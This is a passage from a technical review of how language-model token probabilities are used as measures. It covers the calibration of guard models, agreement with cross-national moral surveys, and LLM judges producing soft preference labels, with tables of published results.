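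Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine such classifiers on 12 datasets. Most were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The researchers tried contextual calibration with a single space as the content-free input, batch calibration, and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts the softmax temperature to change how extreme the log-odds scores are without changing their signs, whereas a prior correction shifts all the scores in one direction. The table gives the average ECE for user messages and the probability of "safe" when the message is a single space, both in percent.

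| Classifier | "Safe" for a space | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 75.5 | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 98.9 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 90.5 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 29.4 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 53.1 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

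Contextual calibration helped five of the six classifiers a little and made WildGuard much worse. When the message is a single space, WildGuard's odds of "safe" are 199 to 1. This prior is right, because an empty message is safe, but the correction removes it, so a message counts as safe only if its original probability of "safe" was above 99.5%. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of only harmful requests, but raised it from 5.0% to 25.5% on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

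Batch calibration raised the average error for all six. It centres the scores on the average item, so it works best when about half the items are safe. On the set containing only harmful requests, it increased WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues also suspect that this kind of imbalance is the cause. A study of evaluative words would have the same problem if most of its actions were good.

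For assistants' replies, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine classifiers, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven, including the best-calibrated one, MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Part of the difficulty is that the classifiers also react to the user's request. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a single space, the three Llama-Guard models gave "safe" an average probability of 62 to 63% after harmless requests but only 16 to 29% after harmful ones, although the blank reply was equally harmless in both cases. No single constant can correct this error, because its size depends on the request.

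## Agreement with human moral ratings

Premise 4 requires that items people rate higher also receive higher scores. Subtracting a constant word prior doesn't change a correlation, so researchers can test this with uncorrected scores. Moral questions suit the test because large international surveys record how people answer them. Word probabilities often agree with these surveys, but the agreement varies greatly with the model, the frame and the study. Much of the agreement seems to come from differences between topics, such as divorce and theft, rather than between countries.

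### A moral direction in BERT

Before researchers compared word probabilities with moral surveys, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for moral judgments inside BERT, an older model that fills in blanks (*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, 2021). They put good, bad and neutral verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and converted each question into a sentence embedding, a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They then calculated the direction along which the points differed most, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. The moral score of any other phrase is its position along this direction.

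The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. They depended on the verb's object as well as the verb, since "killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0. Some scores clearly disagreed with the human answers, such as the −0.6 for "eating meat", which about 90% of the online participants approved of.

The correlation with human ratings depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues took their verbs from the most positive and most negative actions in an earlier study, plus some in between. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best. Choosing the verbs this way therefore put some human knowledge of right and wrong into the measure.

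The researchers also tried a test closer to measuring the likelihood of evaluative words. They had BERT fill the blank in "[action] is a [blank] behaviour". For "stealing money", the most likely word was "criminal". But for "helping old people", "dangerous" and "normal" were more likely than "good", and "harming strangers" produced "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". A list of likely words doesn't give a score, and the researchers used these examples only as illustrations.

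### Five word pairs and two surveys

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) turned such predictions into numbers by fixing the answer words in advance. The template was "In [country] [topic] is [judgment]", with five pairs of judgments: always justifiable/never justifiable, morally good/morally bad, right/wrong, ethically right/ethically wrong and ethical/unethical. The score is the average of five log-odds scores, one per pair, each calculated from the last token of the judgment. Using the last token is a poor choice for the first pair because both judgments end in "justifiable", so that pair's score compares how predictable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never" but leaves out how likely "always" and "never" are.

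The human ratings came from three sources. The first was the 100 items that Schramowski and colleagues' online participants had rated in English. The second was the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 behaviours are, including divorce, cheating on taxes and political violence. The third was a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which asked people in 40 countries whether eight behaviours are morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. For both surveys, Ramezani and Xu averaged the answers for each topic in each country. They also gave GPT-3 a multiple-choice version of the questions. GPT-3's correlations with the human ratings were as follows.

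| Human ratings | Items | Word probabilities | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers' norms | 100 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| World Values Survey, no country in the prompt | 1,028 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| World Values Survey, country in the prompt | 1,028 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Pew, no country in the prompt | 312 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Pew, country in the prompt | 312 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Word probabilities did better than multiple choice on the World Values Survey but worse on Pew. The 0.85 is much higher than the other figures partly because nearly everyone agrees about many of the 100 items, such as killing people, whereas the surveys concentrate on contested topics.

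The wording of the frame mattered more than the choice of method. When Ramezani and Xu used "People in [country] believe [topic] is", GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08, while its correlation with Pew rose from 0.50 to 0.54. The drop is odd, because the longer frame states more clearly whose opinion the sentence is about. A test using only that frame and the World Values Survey would have suggested that GPT-3's likelihoods barely reflected moral attitudes abroad.

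*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) tried to replicate the work with small models, using the same two frames and five word pairs. It did not reproduce the original correlations for GPT-2 Large. Ramezani and Xu had found 0.21 with the World Values Survey and 0.47 with Pew, while the replication found −0.03 and −0.23. The sign of a correlation could also depend on the word pair, which averaging over the five pairs hides. With the frame "People in [country] believe", the scores of the multilingual model BLOOMZ-560M correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.30 for ethical/unethical and at −0.36 for morally good/morally bad.

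### Word probabilities and ratings after reasoning

In *EvalMORAAL*, the largest comparison of word probabilities with written ratings, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models on 1,357 country-topic combinations from the same two surveys. For the word probabilities, they used both frames and five word pairs, two of them new (acceptable/unacceptable and moral/immoral). For the ratings, they asked each model to recall the country's main norms about the topic, reason step by step, and finish with a number from −1 to 1. They repeated this five times and averaged the numbers.

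| Model | World Values Survey: words | World Values Survey: rating | Pew: words | Pew: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.821 | 0.903 | 0.765 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.880 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.661 | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.879 |

The ratings had a higher correlation than the word probabilities for every model on both surveys. The average difference was 0.098 on the World Values Survey, with little variation between models, and 0.168 on Pew, where it ranged from 0.053 to 0.323. The two methods differed in more than the form of the answer, so these results may not mean that word probabilities are the worse measure.

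The model reasoned before giving its ratings, and in the first step it was asked to recall the local norms. The word probabilities were measured without prior reasoning, using short frames that don't mention those norms.

Averaging also helped the ratings. Five ratings of the same item had an average variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35, on a scale only 2 points long. Suppose the averaged ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 across items and a correlation of 0.80 with the survey. With one rating per item, the correlation would fall to about 0.68. Averaging could therefore add more to the correlation than the advantage on the World Values Survey. A word probability needs no averaging because it is already the exact frequency that repeated samples would approach.

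Some word probabilities were rough estimates. If a service returned no log-probabilities, the researchers had the model produce a single token 20 times and counted how often the answer word appeared, adding 1 to the count and 2 to the total to avoid zeros. If two answer words have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, neither appears in 44% of such sets of 20, and the estimated log-odds score is then 0 instead of 1.10. A single token also can't distinguish "morally good" from "morally bad" unless the prompt already includes "morally". *EvalMORAAL* does not list the models whose probabilities were estimated this way. Claude 3 Opus was presumably one of them, since Buchanan and Foster report that Anthropic's interface returns no log-probabilities. Random error usually lowers a correlation, so it probably made word probabilities appear to agree less with human ratings than they do.

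In a related study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a number straight away, which helps separate the effect of the answer's form from that of the reasoning. The table shows both studies' correlations for GPT-4o, first with the World Values Survey and then with Pew.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
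|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.795 and 0.768 | not measured |
| Written rating | 0.504 and 0.618 | 0.890 and 0.880 |

Without reasoning, the word probabilities did better than the rating on both surveys. The same was true of GPT-4o mini, by 0.719 to 0.472 and 0.703 to 0.678. The advantage of ratings in *EvalMORAAL* may therefore come from the reasoning and the averaging rather than from writing a number.

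However, the two studies are hard to combine because their results differ sharply where they overlap. For the word probabilities of Llama 3.3 70B, *Exploring Cultural Variations* reports correlations of 0.036 and −0.038, compared with 0.661 and 0.591 in the table above. The studies share a lead author, both surveys, both frames and three of the five word pairs. They are known to differ in how they treat people who gave no answer to the World Values Survey. *EvalMORAAL* places them at the midpoint of the scale, while the other study counts them as 0, which is below the scale's lowest rating of 1, "never justifiable". This difference seems too small to explain a gap of more than 0.6, which is several times the average advantage of ratings. Until someone explains the gap, neither pair of figures is a safe estimate of how well this model's word probabilities match the surveys.

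A fair comparison would fill the empty cell of the table while keeping the model, the items, the wording of the question, the reasoning and the treatment of missing answers the same. A researcher could have the model write its reasoning, stop it just before the verdict, and measure the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable" and, with a request for a rating from 1 to 10, the probability-weighted average rating. Both scores would use exact probabilities after identical reasoning. Repeating the two measurements without reasoning would show how much the reasoning adds to each.

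### What a correlation with survey averages shows

A model's probabilities could correlate perfectly with the surveys without the model endorsing the attitudes in them. To match the surveys, a model has to make "wrong" likely after "In Nigeria, getting a divorce is" and much less likely when the prompt names a country where most people accept divorce. Both probabilities can reflect what the model has learned about attitudes in each country, but they can't both reflect its own view of divorce. Of the three senses of "learned human preferences", these correlations are therefore evidence of knowledge, not of a disposition to choose or recommend anything. Ramezani and Xu add that the knowledge may be second-hand, because English texts about a country's morals often come from people who live elsewhere.

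Frames that don't name a country, such as "[topic] is wrong", come closer to measuring the model's own moral judgments, although a base model still only predicts how such sentences usually end. Schramowski and colleagues similarly argue that BERT's scores reflect the views of the people who wrote its training text and should not be used as moral advice.

A high correlation doesn't even guarantee knowledge of the differences between countries. All the survey correlations above pool topics and countries. Consider a score that ignores the country and gives every topic its worldwide average. Its correlation with the survey is

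$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between topics}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

If differences between topics made up 60% of the variance, this score would reach 0.77 without any information about countries. GPT-3's results on the World Values Survey fit this pattern, since naming the country raised the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.41.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested newer models separately on differences between scenarios and differences between societies. They used ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing or singing, with 10 situations, such as a party. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario. They then correlated the estimates with the human ratings,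 both across scenarios within each society and across societies for each scenario.

| Model | Across scenarios | Across societies | Spread between societies (survey = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models predicted well which behaviours people find more acceptable, but were much worse at predicting how acceptance of a given behaviour varies between societies. They also underestimated the differences between societies, producing less than half the real spread. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it and for variation in the models' own answers raised the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Asking in the local language didn't help much either. None of the models recovered the measured differences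 between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

Accuracy depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over conduct they consider vulgar, which would give models more to learn from. This study used written numerical estimates, so estimates based on word probabilities could be more or less accurate. Still, the study shows that a pooled correlation may reveal little about differences between countries.

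Models' internal representations provide similar evidence. *The Culture Within* (2026) tests whether three models represent two countries more similarly when the countries give more similar answers to the World Values Survey. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlations between the two kinds of similarity were 0.28 for Gemma, 0.34 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen. Neighbouring countries tend to be alike on both measures, so geography alone could produce such a correlation.

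Like a model's average rating, survey averages don't show how much people disagree. They also don't show how people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who accepts divorce may be more likely to accept sex before marriage. A model could match every national average without reproducing these correlations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that common measures of agreement treat each question separately, and proposes comparing the correlations between answers as well.

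### The gap between Western and other countries

Agreement is usually higher for Western countries. In *EvalMORAAL*, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Ramezani and Xu also found higher agreement for Western countries, and looked at which topics caused the errors. GPT-3's word probabilities overstated how acceptable abortion, euthanasia and casual sex are outside the rich West, and understated how acceptable homosexuality and divorce are within it. Errors like these make countries look more alike than they are, and so do the written estimates of newer models.

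Part of the gap may be statistical. A correlation tends to be higher when the ratings are more spread out, even if the model's errors are equally large everywhere. In a hypothetical case, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 in every country. If the topic ratings have a standard deviation of 0.50 in one country and 0.27 in another, the correlations will be about 0.82 and 0.61, the same as the two regional averages. So a lower correlation in a country where people reject nearly every behaviour on the list doesn't necessarily mean that the model's errors are larger there.

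The study of 90 societies partly supports this explanation. All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between error and development of −0.52 to −0.77. But more developed societies also had more widely spread ratings and less unusual norms. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both, most or all of the link with development disappeared. Development and spread are correlated at 0.71, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

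The models showed a different kind of Western lean when the researchers named no society. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers, so the models' default was their own picture of American norms. A frame that names no country may likewise measure an assumed country's norms instead of general human ones.

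### Survey data in the training text

Models' training data may also have included the survey results. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the Pew survey's website. But the scores and country rankings it generated when prompted did not match the real ones, so it had not memorised the results accurately.

They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on sentences such as "A person in [country] believes [topic] is not justifiable", made from individual answers to the World Values Survey. Its correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic left out of the training, but only from 0.29 to 0.51 on topics left out entirely. Its correlation with the English speakers' norms fell from 0.80 to 0.71. Ordinary training text contains survey results in a far less concentrated form, but a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 doesn't require broad moral knowledge. The instruction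 in *EvalMORAAL* to recall a country's norms could also lead a model to use remembered survey results in its reasoning, which would improve its ratings more than its word probabilities.

Changes in attitudes offer a way to test for this. Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the ratings from 20 years earlier, and compared the estimated changes with the changes between two real surveys. Across 120 scenarios, the correlation was 0.46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 0.00 and 0.24 for the other models. Without the scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which became much more acceptable, the correlation was 0.35 for Gemini and close to zero or slightly negative for the others.

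Pew's more recent data would allow a similar test of word probabilities. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in 25 countries. The share of Indian adults who call divorce morally wrong rose from 53% to 65% in about a decade, while in Nigeria it fell from 61% to 55%. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), the answer options were again "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" and "not a moral issue", except that the United States version used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". A researcher could compare the scores of a model whose training data end before the results were released in March 2026 with the 2013 and 2025 answers on the items that changed most. Memorised results could not explain a closer match to the 2025 answers, but a closer match to the 2013 answers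 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the old survey or learned from older texts.

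## Agreement with human choices between responses

The surveys asked people to rate behaviours one at a time, but to train an assistant, developers need to know which of two responses to the same request people would choose. Human choices are expensive to collect, so developers often prompt a language model, called a judge model, to rate or compare responses instead. Its verdict is usually a single token, such as a digit or an option letter, so researchers can read the probability of every possible verdict. These probabilities usually predict people's choices better than the written verdict does, mainly because they break ties. However, most of the evidence concerns digits and letters, and only part of it applies to words such as "good".

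### From option letters to training labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model label pairs of responses for harmlessness. The prompt contained a written principle, a conversation and two responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the two letters so that they added up to 1, and trained a reward model on the results. The label for response A was therefore its share, p = σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the logits of the letters. A label of this kind is a soft label, whereas a hard label records only which response won. With d for the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss for one pair is

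$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when d = z_A − z_B. The reward model therefore learns to match the gap between the two rewards to the judge's log-odds score. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.60, the target gap is 0.41, and if it gives A 0.95, the target is 2.94. With hard labels, both pairs would push the gap upwards without limit.

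When the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, the probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the target gap below 0.41 in either direction.

Lee and colleagues also trained on soft labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), averaging each label over both orders of the two responses. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) rates one text at a time by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

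### Why the average rating beats the most likely one

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the accuracy of a judge's most likely verdict with that of the probability-weighted average of its possible verdicts. The study used four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. The judges rated single responses from 1 to 9, rated two responses in one prompt, or chose the better of two. A correct choice counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a wrong choice as 0.

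The test pairs came from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which people had checked which response was better, and from MT-Bench, where people compared chatbots' answers. To measure accuracy on MT-Bench, the researchers kept only the 1,132 pairs on which all human judges agreed, which were relatively clear cases.

The average did better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, test set and prompt (with or without reasoning). The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench when the judges rated one response at a time.

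| Judge | No reasoning: most likely | No reasoning: average | After reasoning: most likely | After reasoning: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Most of the gain from averaging comes from breaking ties. Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 with probability 0.45, and gives the other a 7 with probability 0.90 and a 6 with probability 0.10. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.45 and 6.90. When Llama judged without reasoning, its most likely ratings were tied for 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and comparing averages on those pairs identified the better response 69% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking these ties adds about 0.35 × (0.69 −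 0.50), or 6.7 points, out of a total gain of 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. Where the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

With a finer scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely ratings were tied slightly more often (20% of pairs instead of 17%), and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Models favour round numbers. In one test on MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave the typical multiple of five about 18 times the probability of a neighbouring number, so numbers also have something like a word prior. Rounding the average to a whole number worked much better on the finer scale, with ties in only 3% of pairs and an accuracy of 86.5%.

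The low end of the distribution may carry some extra information. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from each average, based on how far the possible ratings fall below it:

$$\text{score} = \bar{k} - \sqrt{\sum_k P(k)\,\max(\bar{k}-k,\,0)^2}$$

A response that might deserve a 2 then scores lower than one with the same average and no such risk. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. These gains are small compared with the gain from using the average.

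### Changing the rating scale

Ties are also common in newer judges. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three recent models score 15,406 responses in several formats and recorded only the verdicts they wrote. When the choices were ACCEPT or REJECT, two or more responses shared the top score for 77–78% of prompts. This fell to 60–66% with ratings from 1 to 5 and 40–47% with scores from 0 to 100. On the 0–100 scale, at least three quarters of the scores were multiples of five, and the judges distinguished about as many levels as a scale with 7 to 10 equally used values would. The study measured accuracy against GPT-4 scores, so it does not show which format agrees best with people.

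In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared judges' ratings with human ratings of summaries, dialogues, explanations, translations and assistants' answers. The weighted average, which they call soft scoring, beat the most likely rating in most usable runs. No scale was reliably best, as each of the five they tried (1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100) gave the highest rank correlation for at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset. In a test on 24 combinations, they used separate validation data to choose a scale and scoring rule for each. This gave an average rank correlation of 0.187, compared with 0.149 for soft scoring on a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 on 1–10. The best choices in hindsight would have reached 0.257, so they often chose the wrong scale even with validation data.

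Other researchers have also found that the range of the rating scale affects results. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale, although the pattern varied between test sets. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the range lowered results on the Arena-Hard benchmark by as much as 7.5 points. The change affected tasks that call for judgment more than tasks with checkable answers.

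### How reasoning narrows the distribution

In the study by Wang and colleagues, reasoning narrowed the judges' distributions over ratings. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench responses from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its distribution averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points after a brief written explanation. Once the model has written, for example, that a response is accurate but shallow, that text mostly determines the rating. A different explanation might have led to a different rating, but the probabilities after the first one don't reflect that possibility.

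The variance of a rating R over all the explanations E that a model might write has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(R \mid E)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid E]\big)$$

Reading the probabilities after one explanation captures the uncertainty left after that explanation, but not the variation between explanations. To capture that variation, a researcher has to sample several explanations and average the results, as the study of moral ratings after reasoning did with five runs per item. Wang and colleagues used one explanation per item, so their results don't rule out that reasoning with repeated sampling would do better.

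Reasoning usually lowered accuracy when the judges wrote only one explanation. When the researchers used each judge's average rating, the prompt without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. For single responses on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the average rating by 6.5 points across the four judges, but raised the accuracy of the most likely rating by only 1.4 points. Reading the probabilities therefore helps most when the model hasn't already reached a verdict.

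Small models were less accurate at choosing the better of two responses when they answered without reasoning. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama fell from 80.0% to 76.5%, and Mistral from 73.5% to 65.5%. A direct comparison requires a model to weigh two long texts in a single step, which may be too much for a small model. Asking for a rating of each response in the same prompt largely avoided the problem. Prometheus then reached 80.9% without reasoning. GPT-4o could compare responses directly without reasoning. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 90.5% without reasoning and 88.6% with it, although reasoning helped slightly on MT-Bench.

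All four judges date from 2024, and the prompt asked for only a short explanation. Models since trained to reason at length may behave differently, and their interfaces often return no token probabilities while reasoning is on.

### The order of the two responses

A judge that sees two responses together may favour the first or the second because of its position, as models did when choosing between investment portfolios. Researchers usually present each pair in both orders, but how they combine the answers can change the result. Suppose a judge gives response X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. If the researcher records only the winner in each order, the responses tie with one win each. If the researcher averages the probabilities, X wins with 0.65.

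Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of responses in both orders, choosing either response or a tie after reasoning. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1% and 78.1%. When swapping the order reversed the verdict, the judge still tended to favour the better response more strongly in one order than it favoured the worse one in the other.

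With two options, it makes no difference to the winner whether the researcher averages probabilities or log-odds scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of X in the two orders,

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2} > \frac12 \iff p_1 > 1-p_2 \iff \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} > 0$$

The strength of the preference can still differ. In the example, the average log-odds score is 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.65.

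Recent judge models differ in which position they favour. Gondara and colleagues used verdicts from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the first response. They compared verdicts across the two orders to separate each judge's preference from its position bias b, much as Buchanan and Foster did with logits. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the second position (b = −0.33), while Nemotron-3-Nano favoured the first (b = 0.89). When the two responses were identical, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42% of the time. A correction that suits one judge could therefore make another judge's bias worse.

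Averaging over both orders removes a constant position bias but can't add information that a judge lacks. After this correction, DeepSeek's and Qwen's preferences for individual responses correlated with the gaps between GPT-4's scores at 0.44 and 0.37, respectively. Nemotron's correlated at only 0.10, so its uncorrected verdicts had reflected little besides position.

Reasoning can make a judge more likely to reverse its preference sharply when the order of the responses is swapped. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses, the average gap between its judgments in the two orders was about the same with and without reasoning, but the average squared gap, which gives large reversals more weight, was more than twice as large with reasoning. Soft labels from a single order are especially risky here because a reward model would learn the reversed preference as a strong one.

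### Uncertain judges and divided people

A soft label of 0.6 can be read as a prediction that 60% of people would choose the response. Testing this reading requires several human judgments of each item. Wang and colleagues used 961 comparisons from MT-Bench that had multiple human judgments, and tested whether the model judges' distributions were wider where people disagreed more. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the standard deviations of the model's distributions and of the human judgments was 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the format. For Llama, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model gave ratings, and about zero when it chose between responses.

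In a second dataset, people rated single responses for five qualities. The spread of GPT-4o's probabilities correlated with the spread of people's ratings at 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but did not correlate for complexity or verbosity. The probabilities therefore contain some information about disagreement, but too little to show how much people disagree about a particular response.

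Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, compared the distributions directly. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model's probabilities q_i equal the proportions p_i of people who gave each answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an answer many people chose. If people split 60 to 40, the divergence is 1.17 when the model's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 2.09 when they are 0.999 and 0.001. The table shows the results for MT-Bench, where people could choose either response or a tie. Accuracy is the proportion of items on which the model's most likely answer matched the most common human answer.

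| Model | Training | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 2.48 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 5.63 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.36 | 62.0 |
| | Most common human answer | 0.83 | 63.0 |
| | Human distribution | 0.68 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1.58 | 53.4 |
| | Most common human answer | 0.82 | 61.4 |
| | Human distribution | 0.72 | 63.6 |

Without further training, Llama had the lowest divergence and the lowest accuracy, so a model can match the human distribution better simply by being less certain. Qwen's original probabilities were much too extreme. Training on human distributions cut its divergence by about 80% but raised its accuracy by less than 2 points.

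MT-Bench overstates the mismatch because some of its items have only one human judgment, which counts as unanimous agreement. However, the divergence was also high for news summaries with several raters each, at 2.82 for GPT-4o and 4.94 for Qwen. Soft labels from an untrained judge are therefore better evidence of which response people prefer than of how many people prefer it.

### The probability of "yes" and probes on internal activity

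*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing evaluative words rather than digits or letters. The researchers asked judges whether a response was good for its prompt and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They compared this score with a written rating from 1 to 10, the weighted average of the same ratings, and a linear probe, which is a small model trained to predict the quality of a response from another model's internal activity. The table shows the average accuracy in percent over ten sets of response pairs, some labelled by people and others by GPT-4. Where written ratings were tied, the researchers picked a winner at random.

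| Judge | Written rating | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

For the first four judges, the probability of "yes" did about as well as written ratings, and three of them did better with the weighted average. On MT-Bench, where people made the choices, the probability of "yes" was 64–66% accurate and written ratings were 65% accurate. The accuracy of "yes" varied more on other sets. With Selene-1, it was 47% on long answers to questions, compared with 76% for the weighted average.

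The probability of "yes" also had a lower linear correlation with ratings of single responses than the weighted average did (about 0.5 compared with about 0.6 in the three judges other than Qwen and Prometheus). The probability was usually close to 0 or 1, and log-odds scores would spread those values out.

The near-zero results for Prometheus are misleading because they reflect low answer mass caused by a poor frame, not the model's ability to judge responses. Girrbach and colleagues explain that the model does not follow prompts asking for only a number or only "yes" or "no", so the next token was presumably something else. Wang and colleagues started the same model's reply with a fixed phrase that made a rating the natural next token, and the weighted average of its ratings was 75.2% accurate on RewardBench without reasoning.

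Girrbach and colleagues tried the probes on three judges, and the probes did at least as well as the probability of "yes" for all of them. The probes also needed few assumptions about labels. Average accuracy differed by at most one point between a version that used preference labels from GPT-4 and one that treated responses from strong models as better than responses from weak ones.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared probes with token scores on 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. The token score was the weighted average of the five digits, rounded to a whole number. The researchers trained the probes on a few dozen features of the judges' internal activity, using the experts' ratings of 1,280 summaries. The table shows agreement on the other 320 summaries. A value of 1 means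 perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

| Quality | Gemma 3 27B: digits | Gemma 3 27B: probe | Qwen 3.5 27B: digits | Qwen 3.5 27B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

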